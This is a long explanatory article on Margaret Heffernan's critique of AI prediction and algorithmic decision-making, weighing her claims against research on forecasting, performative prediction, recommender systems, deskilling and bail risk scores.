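# Margaret Heffernan's critique of AI prediction and algorithmic decision-making

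## Who is Margaret Heffernan, and what is her case against algorithmic prediction?

Margaret Heffernan is a writer on management, a broadcaster and a former chief executive of technology companies. She argues that human affairs are too complex for reliable prediction, that companies selling prediction end up directing people's behaviour instead, and that handing decisions to software weakens human judgment and hides who is responsible. She writes for executives and general readers and argues mostly from business cases and interviews.

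Born in Texas and raised in the Netherlands, Heffernan studied at Cambridge and, according to TED, the organisation that hosts her best-known talks, produced drama and documentaries for the BBC for 13 years. In 1994 the head of CMGI, a Boston company that launched internet start-ups, hired her to build one of them, as Hill (2014) recounts in *Margaret Heffernan, the collaborative capitalist*. She spent eight years there running, buying and selling businesses, among them the software firm InfoMation, and then returned to Britain to write. *Wilful Blindness* (2011) dealt with people and organisations that ignore dangers in plain view, such as the fraud at Enron. *Uncharted* (2020), which came out just as COVID-19 took hold in Britain, is her main book on prediction, and *Embracing Uncertainty* (2025) holds up artists as people who work well without knowing how things will turn out. She is also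 a professor of practice at the University of Bath. In a personal interview with The Irish Times, *Margaret Heffernan* (2026), she called herself "permanently dissatisfied with received wisdom". (The Irish retail executive Margaret Heffernan is a different person.)

### Complicated and complex

Most of her case concerns predictive AI, which estimates an unknown or future fact about a person or event from patterns in past data. Credit scores and prisoners' reoffending scores are examples. The software compares a person with earlier people whose outcomes are on record and turns the comparison into a probability. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images, music or code. Heffernan addressed it later, and her objections to it are partly different.

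Her case rests on a distinction between complicated and complex systems, which she sets out most fully in *Prepare for Surprises* (2021). Complicated systems are linear and follow rules, like an assembly line, so a manager can measure them, plan them and make them efficient. Complex systems have patterns that do not repeat regularly, very small changes can have large effects, and it is often unclear what caused what. In *Margaret Heffernan on acting in times of uncertainty*, she told Anderson (2021) that air travel contains both. Check-in, baggage and catering involve several companies but run in much the same way every day. A plane in the air may meet a bird strike or a freak storm, so aircraft carry more engines and operating systems than they need.

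Her favourite example comes from her 2019 TED talk *The Human Skills We Need in an Unpredictable World*. An American supermarket chain, which she does not name, replaced the teams that looked after meat, vegetables and bakery with an algorithm that assigned tasks. Employees clocked in, received a task, did it and came back for another. The algorithm could not predict when a customer would drop a box of eggs, a child would knock over a display, or the local high school would tell every pupil to bring in a coconut. The chain had cut the slack that let the old teams cope with such events.

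The story is an anecdote, with no figures for sales or costs before and after. It also supports a narrower point than the one she draws from it. The store suffered because it had no spare staff, and a chain could presumably keep the allocation software and still roster a few extra people. Her objection applies when managers use the software to justify cutting spare staff, as this chain did.

Heffernan also claims that over the past 20 or 30 years, globalisation and constant communication have moved much of the world from complicated to complex. She gives examples, such as an iPhone that depends on suppliers in more than 20 countries, but doesn't measure the change. Epidemics, her best example of unpredictability, are also much older than globalisation.

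### The argument in five steps

Put in order, her case runs as follows.

1. **The future of a complex system cannot be known in detail.** Epidemics are "generally certain but specifically ambiguous", a phrase from *Uncharted* that she explained to Aviva Investors (2020): more will come, and nobody can say when, where or which disease. She says the same of banking crashes and forest fires. More data does not cure the problem, because every model leaves things out and its makers' value judgments decide what. Even the best forecasters, she says, see only about 400 days ahead.
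2. **Technology companies sell certainty about it anyway.** The internet business rested on the idea that enough data would predict everything, she told Aubrey (2021), in *How to Thrive in Uncharted Times*, and thirty years of trying have shown that it does not.
3. **When prediction fails, they steer behaviour instead.** In *Expert View*, an article she wrote in February 2020, Heffernan points to Amazon's patent for "anticipatory shipping", which means sending goods before the customer orders them. She expects people to keep unwanted parcels out of forgetfulness or laziness, so that the company makes the sale whether or not its forecast was right. Presenting a technology's spread as a settled fact, which she calls the "propaganda of inevitability", is steering on a larger scale.
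4. **People who depend on the systems lose skill and choice.** She is content to let a phone remember phone numbers. Judgment she regards as a different matter, since people keep it only by using it.
5. **Responsibility passes to firms that need not explain themselves.** Her cases are software that helps decide who gets parole, which children are at risk at home and which teachers lose their jobs. When such a system makes a mistake, nobody can find out how, because its workings are a trade secret.

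Heffernan's points about skill and responsibility do not depend on the forecasts being bad. A parole board that relies on an accurate system whose workings it cannot inspect still learns nothing from its decisions, and the prisoner still has nobody to argue with. Evidence that prediction works better than she thinks would therefore weaken the opening of her case but not these later points.

The opening of her argument is easier to challenge. She treats "cannot be known in detail" and "cannot usefully be estimated" as interchangeable, but the second is a much stronger claim. An insurer who doesn't know which house will burn can still use the general certainty she grants to price policies. She allows for this when she is more careful, as when she told Aubrey that forecasts have their uses and that the danger lies in believing them. There is also some tension between her claims that people are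 too complex to predict and that companies can steer them, since steering people requires some idea of how they will respond. The two claims are consistent only if influencing a choice takes less knowledge than predicting it, which may well be true for a company that controls what its customers see.

### Preparing instead of predicting

Heffernan's alternative to prediction is preparedness, which the synopsis of *Uncharted* describes as doing today everything that you might need for tomorrow. She contrasts it with planning, which requires knowing what is coming, and describes the change as a shift from "just in time" to "just in case".

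Heffernan's model is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds research into new vaccines against epidemic diseases. According to her account in *Prepare for Surprises*, CEPI's founders began in 2017 by asking what they would wish they had been doing before an epidemic broke out. They started developing vaccines in advance for Lassa, Nipah, Rift Valley fever, chikungunya and the beta coronaviruses. They built relationships with people around the world who would have to trust one another in a crisis, because there would be no time to build trust during an outbreak. They also opened negotiations with manufacturers before they had any vaccines ready to produce. Heffernan cheerfully acknowledges that some of the vaccines and relationships will never be of use. The arrangement is inefficient but, in her terms, robust, because it does not depend on any single guess.

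COVID-19 made this look very good. CEPI had been an early investor in Moderna, which made one of the first successful vaccines. UnHerd's reviewer noticed that, well before the end of 2019, CEPI's chief executive had told Heffernan that beta coronaviruses, the group that includes the COVID-19 virus, had pandemic potential.

That remark was itself a loose forecast, though. CEPI picked its diseases by asking which posed the biggest risk and which were most likely to yield a vaccine, and both are questions about probability. Another of her examples, the extra capital that banks have had to hold since the financial crisis, also requires prediction, because how much is enough depends on how likely a crash is and how bad it might be. CEPI's kind of preparedness relies on rough, general predictions and avoids depending entirely on precise ones. This is a sensible position, and a milder one than her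 attacks on forecasting suggest.

Heffernan recommends small experiments because, she argues, nobody can work out in advance how a complex system will react. Her main example is home nursing in the Netherlands, where managers had prescribed visits to the minute. A nurse, Jos de Blok, proposed letting nurses decide what each patient needed, and the company he built on the idea, Buurtzorg, spread across the country. Heffernan reports that patients recovered in half the time and that costs fell by 30 per cent, or by 33 per cent in a later telling. She doesn't describe a comparison group in either telling, so the size of the effect rests on her word and de Blok's. She also reports that de Blok tried something similar with the fire service, but it failed because the service was too centralised.

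A smaller example comes from the Bank of England, where the chief data officer, Oliver Burrows, had a growing workload and no new money, so he asked his whole workforce for ideas. Opening the leadership team's meetings to everyone achieved little because people soon stopped coming. But a few young engineers suggested a new way of coding data that brought a tenfold improvement, and Burrows said nobody at the top would have thought of it.

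For choices too large to try out, Heffernan recommends scenario planning. A mixed group writes three or four plausible stories about the future and asks of each what they would wish they had been doing now. Pierre Wack developed the method at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, and he distrusted computer models because their makers grow too attached to them to notice contrary evidence. (Heffernan told Anderson that Shell had imagined a fall in oil prices and was ready when one came in 1973. The shock of that year was a steep rise.)

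The last part of Heffernan's remedy is public deliberation. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, in *Is Silicon Valley Nudging Us Towards an Authoritarian Future?*, describes the Irish example she uses in *Uncharted*. Before the referendums on marriage equality and abortion, Ireland picked citizens at random to study the question, hear from experts and deliberate among themselves. The outcomes surprised nearly everybody. Heffernan values the way people come to accept the result. She told Anderson that those who dislike a citizens' assembly's decision can live with it because they can see that the process was open, informed and fair.

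She holds AI to the same standard. In a February 2025 essay, *Margaret Heffernan on embracing uncertainty*, she writes that a good decision is one that people who disagree with it can still understand and accept, and that its legitimacy comes from who took part and what they demonstrably knew. Both are hard to see with AI. But an assembly takes months to settle one question for a whole country, while a bank decides on thousands of loans a week. The Irish example is therefore more useful for setting the rules for such decisions than for applying them.

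### What she grants to technology

Heffernan rejects the label "anti-tech", citing her years running technology companies. In *Expert View*, early in the pandemic, she conceded that AI from the Canadian firm BlueDot had spotted the COVID-19 outbreak a week before the American disease-control agency announced it. The software combed through news reports and data on animal and plant diseases. AI applied to flight data then produced generally accurate predictions of where the disease would spread. But she argues that software can detect an epidemic quickly once the pathogen has appeared, not predict that one is about to start.

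She concedes more here than she seems to notice. Where a virus spreads depends on where people travel, which is human behaviour on a very large scale, and by her own account the forecast was about right.

She also accepts efficiency wherever work is predictable, and notes that Buurtzorg automated much of its back office while freeing its nurses from schedules. In *Artificial stupidity*, a 2025 article under her byline in Director Magazine, she says that AI is already speeding up drug development by picking out promising molecules from a range far too large to test by hand. A new medicine has typically cost $2.6 billion and taken 12 to 15 years, with less than a one-in-ten chance of success. She also praises Apple's search for a new aluminium alloy that halved a laptop's carbon footprint. She thinks companies get this sort of value from AI when they ask specific, imaginative questions of their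 own rich data. The February essay is more reserved. In it, she says that AI "shows promise" and is not out of bounds, but that people must examine and debate what it proposes, and ask who benefits and who is harmed.

### After ChatGPT: artists and copyright

Heffernan had complained that predictive software could not do what its sellers promised. She had nearly the opposite worry about generative AI, which did some creative work well enough to take artists' jobs.

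Heffernan (2025) made that case in an article on AI and artists, published the day before *Embracing Uncertainty*. She writes that AI companies built their products by scraping, or copying creative work from the internet in bulk, without paying for it. She likens this to "automating shoplifting" because copyright exists automatically from the moment an artist makes something. The products can then produce endless derivative works that compete with the originals. The scriptwriter Alison Hume discovered that AI companies had scraped the subtitles of her television scripts, which could now be used to generate scripts without her.

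Some of the evidence is shaky. Heffernan says in this article that jobs creating images fell by 35 per cent "in just seven months". *Artificial stupidity* gives the same figure for January 2022 to July 2023, a year and a half that began well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In her comparison with shoplifting, Heffernan also assumes that training on copied work breaks the law, which is the question in many of the lawsuits she mentions.

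The British government was consulting on the matter at the time, and she describes three options: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, or let AI companies use any work whose maker has not opted out. She wants licences, arguing that doing nothing would leave artists with a law that no longer protects them, and that an opt-out would make them defend every piece separately through a bureaucratic process with no workable means of enforcement.

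Heffernan is angriest that the issue is framed as a choice between technology and the arts. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had warned that young people who hoped to work in technology might have to leave the country if artists kept their legal protection. Heffernan calls this a false binary. She argues that artists and scientists both seek out uncertainty because discoveries lie there, and that employers say they want the creative thinking that the arts teach. She adds that the creative industries grew by 6.9 per cent in the year to September 2022, against 1.2 per cent for the whole economy, though recovery from pandemic closures may have inflated the creative industries' growth. She concludes that Britain needs both AI and the arts, well funded and better understood.

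This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the arts are a luxury, but less of an answer to Kyle's economic point, since compulsory licences would cost AI developers money and a country that values both industries still has to decide who pays. Heffernan is also not neutral, since she chairs the board of DACS, a British artists' rights organisation, according to the programme notes for *Don't Wait for All the Data* (Wormgoor, 2025). But her interest in the question predates ChatGPT. Her list of her own articles includes one from July 2021 that proposes a levy on technology to pay artists.

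She also makes a more practical objection for business readers, that a firm using the same chatbot as its rivals will sound like them. Chatbots learn from public text, where what is common is not necessarily what is important, so their writing tends to become banal. Many readers would have recognised this description of the chatbots of 2025, but it is the part of her case most likely to become outdated.

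Her Substack post *USE IT OR LOSE IT* is more personal. Heffernan would not let an AI agent email her friends or arrange lunch with her daughter, and she will not let one write for her, because she finds out what she thinks by shaping the sentences. Towards the end she repeats, almost word for word, a passage from the 2019 talk about technologies that force a standardised model of a predictable reality onto a surprising world. In 2019 she was talking about parenting apps, digital medical records and software that nudges people through their choices. The criticism applies less directly to a chatbot that drafts emails, which isn't meant to predict the future.

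## Can AI predict what people will do, and do its predictions make themselves true?

Heffernan told Aubrey that the best forecasters can see about 400 days ahead, and the rest of us about 150. In an interview with Bryant (2021), *Our Mental Models For Trying To Forecast The Future Just Don't Work*, she credited both figures to early research by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. She concluded that management is a three-legged stool of forecasting, planning and execution, and that the forecasting leg is broken.

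### Where the 400 days come from

Tetlock's best-known data come from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. His team recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events. Each year it picked the most accurate 2 per cent and called them superforecasters. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, cites two comparisons that resemble Heffernan's. Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. In a seminar, Tetlock said superforecasters did about as well at 400 days as ordinary people did at about 80.

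Heffernan's figure of 400 probably comes from the seminar, but her figure of 150 appears in neither comparison. Both comparisons measure how much better one group forecasts than another, not how far ahead forecasting stops working. The tournament was also poorly suited to finding such a limit, since most of its questions ran for less than a year.

Tetlock thinks foresight fades. He wrote that experts' accuracy in his earlier study fell toward chance about five years out, and that he knew of no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the very obvious. He has since softened this a little. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at judging which countries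 would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at judging which borders would move. The samples were small, and the researchers had picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Still, the result is evidence against a single time limit on foresight that applies to every subject.

A calculation in the same paper makes Heffernan's phrase "generally certain but specifically ambiguous" more exact. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, nobody could name the year in which it will happen, but the chance of at least one occurrence in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

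Stuart Ritchie, a psychology researcher who reviewed *Uncharted* for UnHerd, thought that Heffernan "overeggs things" in calling the future unknowable, because some predictions, such as those of heart attacks, are possible and very desirable. He also pointed out that she praises superforecasters, who state probabilities that are scored months later against what happened. At the time, one superforecaster, Tom Liptay, was beating a panel of 30 disease experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths. Ritchie agreed with Heffernan about over-certainty, though. The British government delayed its first lockdown partly because it believed it knew how soon people would tire of the rules, and he doubted that behavioural science could support any such belief.

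### AI against the superforecasters

Heffernan told Bryant in 2021 that AI wouldn't help in complex conditions, because it learns from historical data and can't predict new patterns. Researchers have tested this claim a good deal since.

The main test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. It tests AI systems on questions whose answers aren't yet known. Some questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict records, others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards anything outdated or irrelevant, and combines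 forecasts from several models.

Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the best AI scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and chatbots with no special preparation scored a little over 61. Perfect forecasts would score 100, and giving every event a 50 per cent chance would score 50. A forecaster who gave a 68.9 per cent chance to events that all happened would score 68.9. That score is well above guessing but far from the certainty that Heffernan accuses technology companies of selling.

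The institute admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the machines are answering different ones now, so it has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, complained in *Not So Fast* that AI was being compared with a human benchmark that no longer changes. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the company added that the questions with known answers skew towards the shortest horizons. This second complaint matters more for Heffernan's argument, since success at forecasting a few weeks ahead is little evidence of success at 400 days.

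*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points per question. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

AI now forecasts elections, wars and interest rates about as well as the best people do, though all three are complex in Heffernan's sense. Her objection that AI learns from historical data applies equally to human forecasters, who also have only the past to learn from. Her critique is stronger on two other kinds of question. Managers mostly want to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another, and experts who spoke to Alexander (2026) for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI still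 trailed superforecasters on such conditional questions. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI itself. In the summer of 2026 they put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year at 5 per cent, and AI went on to solve one.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of collective human forecasts on about a million questions and contracts across four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

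### Predicting one person's life

A lender or social worker can't learn from any of this what will happen to a particular person. Thousands of people write about an election, and a market may put a price on its outcome, but there is far less to read about a family's eviction before it happens.

The main historical test of whether individual lives can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study that had followed American children, most of them born to unmarried parents, since around 2000. The organisers gave competing teams nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship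 and eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training. The organisers showed the teams the outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes were withheld.

Many of the 160 teams that submitted valid entries used machine learning. The organisers scored entries on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everybody. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one earlier measure of the outcome, did almost as well. This result is the strongest evidence for Heffernan's view that people are hard to predict, and it concerns the sort of family that child-protection software assesses.

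In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They found two sources of error. Some events happened after the data ended, so no method could have used them. Other errors came from information missing from the surveys or from having too few families to learn from, and better data could reduce these. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2023) used a far larger dataset, which covered the work and health records of millions of Danes. Their model beat earlier methods at predicting which people between 35 and 65 would die within the next four years. So the limit on accuracy in the American study isn't universal, and it may be much higher for illness than for eviction.

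Predictions can also be profitable when they are not very accurate for individuals. A bank can benefit from sorting thousands of applicants slightly better than its rivals do, even if it doesn't know who will default. Its errors average out over all those applicants, but a person it wrongly refuses bears the full effect of the mistake.

### From prediction to steering

In a podcast that the Institute for New Economic Thinking quotes, Heffernan said that technology companies whose predictions fail are now "trying to drive and dictate our behavior" under the guise of prediction. Her example is Amazon's patent for anticipatory shipping, in which people receive parcels they don't want and forget to return them. She argues that this "isn't prediction; it is forcing customers to do what the business plan requires."

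Amazon's 2013 patent doesn't match this story well. Most of it describes moving goods towards a region where the company expects orders, then adding an address once a customer buys. It also describes delivering a parcel that nobody ordered, which Amazon might let the customer keep as a gift to build goodwill. British and American law already lets people keep unsolicited goods without paying. The patent also doesn't show that Amazon has used the methods it describes.

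The general idea holds even though the example is bad. A company can reduce its prediction errors by learning more about its customers or by changing what they do. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) works out the difference. A small firm whose customers can easily leave has to learn about them, while a dominant platform that decides what people see first can also steer their behavior. Its forecasts will then look better than its understanding of people justifies.

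The "propaganda of inevitability" steers whole societies, by persuading people that there's no point in asking questions. In Heffernan's *Technology, Legitimacy & Social Justice* (2019), the example is the head of Axon, which makes police equipment, speaking about facial recognition cameras. He said that it would be naive to say police shouldn't have the new technologies, because they were going to. A few months later Axon took the advice of its own ethics board and decided against putting face matching on its body cameras. The company had a choice after all. (It returned to the idea, and police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began a trial in late 2025.)

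Another of Heffernan's examples, as Ritchie retells it, is a 2013 prediction by Oxford researchers that machines would have taken 35 per cent of jobs by 2035. She complains that the media coverage "projected inevitability onto what was no more than a hypothesis." She is right about the coverage, but the original study made no such prediction. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk, meaning that computers might be able to do them within perhaps a decade or two. They had experts judge 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. They wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. The 35 per cent came from a later British estimate that they made with the consultancy Deloitte.

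### When the prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can make itself true without propaganda and without anyone intending it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the mathematics of the general case in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when using it changes the data it is about. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best available fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it changes nothing.

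A loan shows how this works. Suppose that a lender charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, and that the extra cost pushes some of them into default. For an invented group of borrowers, let

true default rate = 0.06 + 0.4 × predicted default rate.

The lender starts by predicting 0.20, looks at what happens, and uses each result as its next prediction.

| Round | Predicted rate | Resulting rate |
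|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.116 | 0.1064 |
| Eventually | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each round, the remaining distance to 0.10 shrinks to four-tenths of what it was. If the multiplier had been 1 or more, the numbers would never have settled. At 0.10 the model is exactly right, so an auditor comparing forecasts with defaults would find no fault in it. Yet the default rate would be 0.06 without the effect of the prediction, which means that four in every ten defaults happen because the lender expected them.

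A less accurate prediction can even lead to fewer defaults. If the lender had predicted 0.05, the true default rate would have been 0.08. The model would look worse because it underestimated the risk, but fewer people would default. The lender might lose money on such cheap loans, so it has no obvious reason to try them. It also can't discover the 0.06 from its ordinary records, because everyone in them was charged the higher interest rate. To find out, it would have to vary the interest rate among similar borrowers.

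King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call this the absence of an error signal. People eventually notice a false prediction, but one that has made itself true looks like a success. They describe the same loop in policing. Software marks a district as a likely hotspot, the police send extra patrols, and the patrols record more crime than they otherwise would have. The amount of crime may not have changed, but the software uses those records to make its next forecast.

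It is hard to measure how often predictions make themselves true in real cases, because a prediction that comes true may have been right anyway. A school experiment that King and Mertens use avoids this problem. In the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an American elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to bloom intellectually. They had actually picked about a fifth of the children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained about 12 IQ points on average, against about 8 for the others. Nearly all of the difference came from the two youngest year groups, and later reviewers warned against overstating such effects. But because the names were random, the predictions contained no information about the children, and any accuracy they gained came from how the teachers behaved.

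Other predictions make themselves false. A forecast of a terrible epidemic may frighten people into staying at home, and so turn out wrong. Schools try to make their predictions fail in this way when they identify pupils who are likely to drop out. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly ten years of such warnings in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The system ranked pupils by risk accurately. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had done nothing. It predicted well but had little effect on outcomes, which is the reverse of what Heffernan describes.

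### Does prediction narrow choice?

Heffernan fears that systems built to predict people end up narrowing their lives. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea on Spotify in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. Some users received podcast recommendations based on the music they had played, while others got podcasts popular with people of their age and sex. The personal recommendations raised listening by 29 per cent and cut the variety in what each person heard by about 12 per cent. But variety across all users rose by 6 per cent, so listeners became less like one another, which doesn't fit Heffernan's picture of a standardised public.

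Changing what people watch is also easier than changing what they think. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, Liu, Hu and colleagues altered the political recommendations on a copy of YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's opinions. The exposure was short, so the experiments can't rule out that opinions shift slowly over years.

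Her worry is better founded where an institution does the choosing. If three lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse one good applicant in a thousand. That rises to one in ten if they all use the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), a mathematical study of firms hiring from the same pool, shows that each firm may do better by switching from its own recruiters to a more accurate shared algorithm, yet the firms can end up with worse hires overall once they have all switched. This can happen because firms that share a ranking repeat each other's mistakes, whereas a firm with its own recruiters may notice a good candidate whom another firm overlooked.

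Using separate products doesn't fully solve this. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues compared commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text. The systems failed on the same cases more often than independent mistakes would explain, and improvements to individual systems rarely helped the people whom every system had got wrong.

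## Do people lose judgment and responsibility when algorithms decide?

When every lender's software turns down a good applicant, the applicant needs somebody who can recognise the mistake and has the authority to correct it. Heffernan thinks automation leaves fewer such people. She combines three claims here that need different evidence. The first is that people who let machines think for them get worse at thinking. The second is that a prisoner, parent or teacher harmed by an automated decision cannot find out how it was made or argue with it. The third is that software deciding such cases has crossed from analysis into moral judgment.

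### Which skills are safe to give up?

Heffernan told Aubrey that before handing a task to a machine, people should ask whether they would care if they never did it again, and whether it matters to them or to society. Remembering phone numbers is safe to hand over, but decisions about parole, children at risk and teachers' jobs are not.

In her Substack post *USE IT OR LOSE IT*, Heffernan says she once knew about 100 phone numbers and now knows only her husband's. She also recalls an executive who asked what he should do when AI made a better decision than he did. She wonders how he would know it was better. People develop judgment, she writes, by thinking through the options, arguing about them, choosing, and watching what follows. By letting AI decide, he would skip all of that, and he couldn't defend a choice he hadn't made. Some people answer that critics made the same fuss about pocket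 calculators, but she replies, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that calculators did weaken mental arithmetic.

Her test is useful, but it covers only what people value. It doesn't address how quickly an unused skill fades, whether practice brings it back, or what to do if the machine breaks down, though the one number she remembers is insurance against a breakdown. In *Outsourcing the human toolkit to machines is a mistake*, a review of *Uncharted* for Dialogue Review, Andrew Gunn draws out her argument that people who have lost a skill rely on the technology even more, which makes the whole system less stable. He gives satellite navigation as a small example and just-in-time supply chains as a large one.

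### Has anyone measured the loss?

The closest test of Heffernan's claim comes from four Polish clinics, reported by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology). The clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Their 19 doctors, all experienced, then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the software arrived and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

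This is deskilling in the strict sense, because the doctors already had the skill and the researchers measured it with the software switched off. But the patients in the two periods may have differed, and the doctors may have been busier, since the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than before the clinics had any AI. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software made up for, or something else was lowering the detection rate both with and without the software. Three months is also too short to show whether such a loss lasts.

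The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah cites the colonoscopy result in an essay on deskilling, along with a British study of several hundred people in which younger participants relied more on AI and scored lower on a test of critical thinking. The British study is much weaker evidence because the researchers tested people only once and couldn't tell whether AI had weakened anyone's thinking or weaker thinkers used it more.

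Two randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 gave opposite results. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tested the company's own Gemini tutor. Pupils who used it for eight weeks, in sessions led by teachers, gained 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics. Google DeepMind reported that this was more than a year of typical progress and that stronger pupils gained most. The teachers may explain the difference between the trials, but the trials also differed in the pupils' ages, the subjects and how the researchers measured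 success.

Neither trial shows deskilling. The American students learned less than they would have without the tutor, but nobody showed that they lost a skill they already had. Their result is closer to another of Heffernan's worries, that rising executives who let AI write their emails never learn to express themselves.

### People against formulas

A critic can accept all of this and still ask whether the judgment that people lose was any good. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1950s, and the experts have not done well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies in which professionals and a fixed statistical rule predicted the same outcome in health or behaviour. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the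 studies, and the professionals in only 6 to 16 per cent. Professionals did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, which weakens the claim that meeting a person gives insight that data can't.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made the comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City, where judges had to decide who should wait for trial in jail. Their decisions are hard to check because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. But courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers could therefore use the lenient judges' records to see how the sort of defendant a strict judge would jail behaved when free.

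In simulations, software choosing whom to jail could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. Crime here mostly meant failing to turn up in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, explain the gap by noting that the judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk, and gave too much weight to the current charge. Software trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

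The bail study also exposes a problem in Heffernan's account of how judgment develops. She says people learn by seeing the results of their decisions, but a judge never sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so a judge who is too strict could go decades without seeing any evidence of it.

Later research is more favourable to judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of 1,891 cases, a judge deciding whether to demand cash bail saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases where the judge had not seen it and 75.5 per cent where the judge had, but the judge made just as many mistakes. Following the score alone would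 have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because it would have meant demanding cash from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

These findings are compatible. The New York software was a machine-learning model that researchers built for their study and tested only on old cases, whereas the Wisconsin score adds up points for nine facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and they find no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the recommendations influenced judges less over time. In another study of 62 judges, some improved on the software's decisions by overruling it, but others overruled it for poor reasons, such as an address in another state. Heffernan warned Aubrey about people whose only answer is "that's what the machine said", but American judges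 have not so far fit that description.

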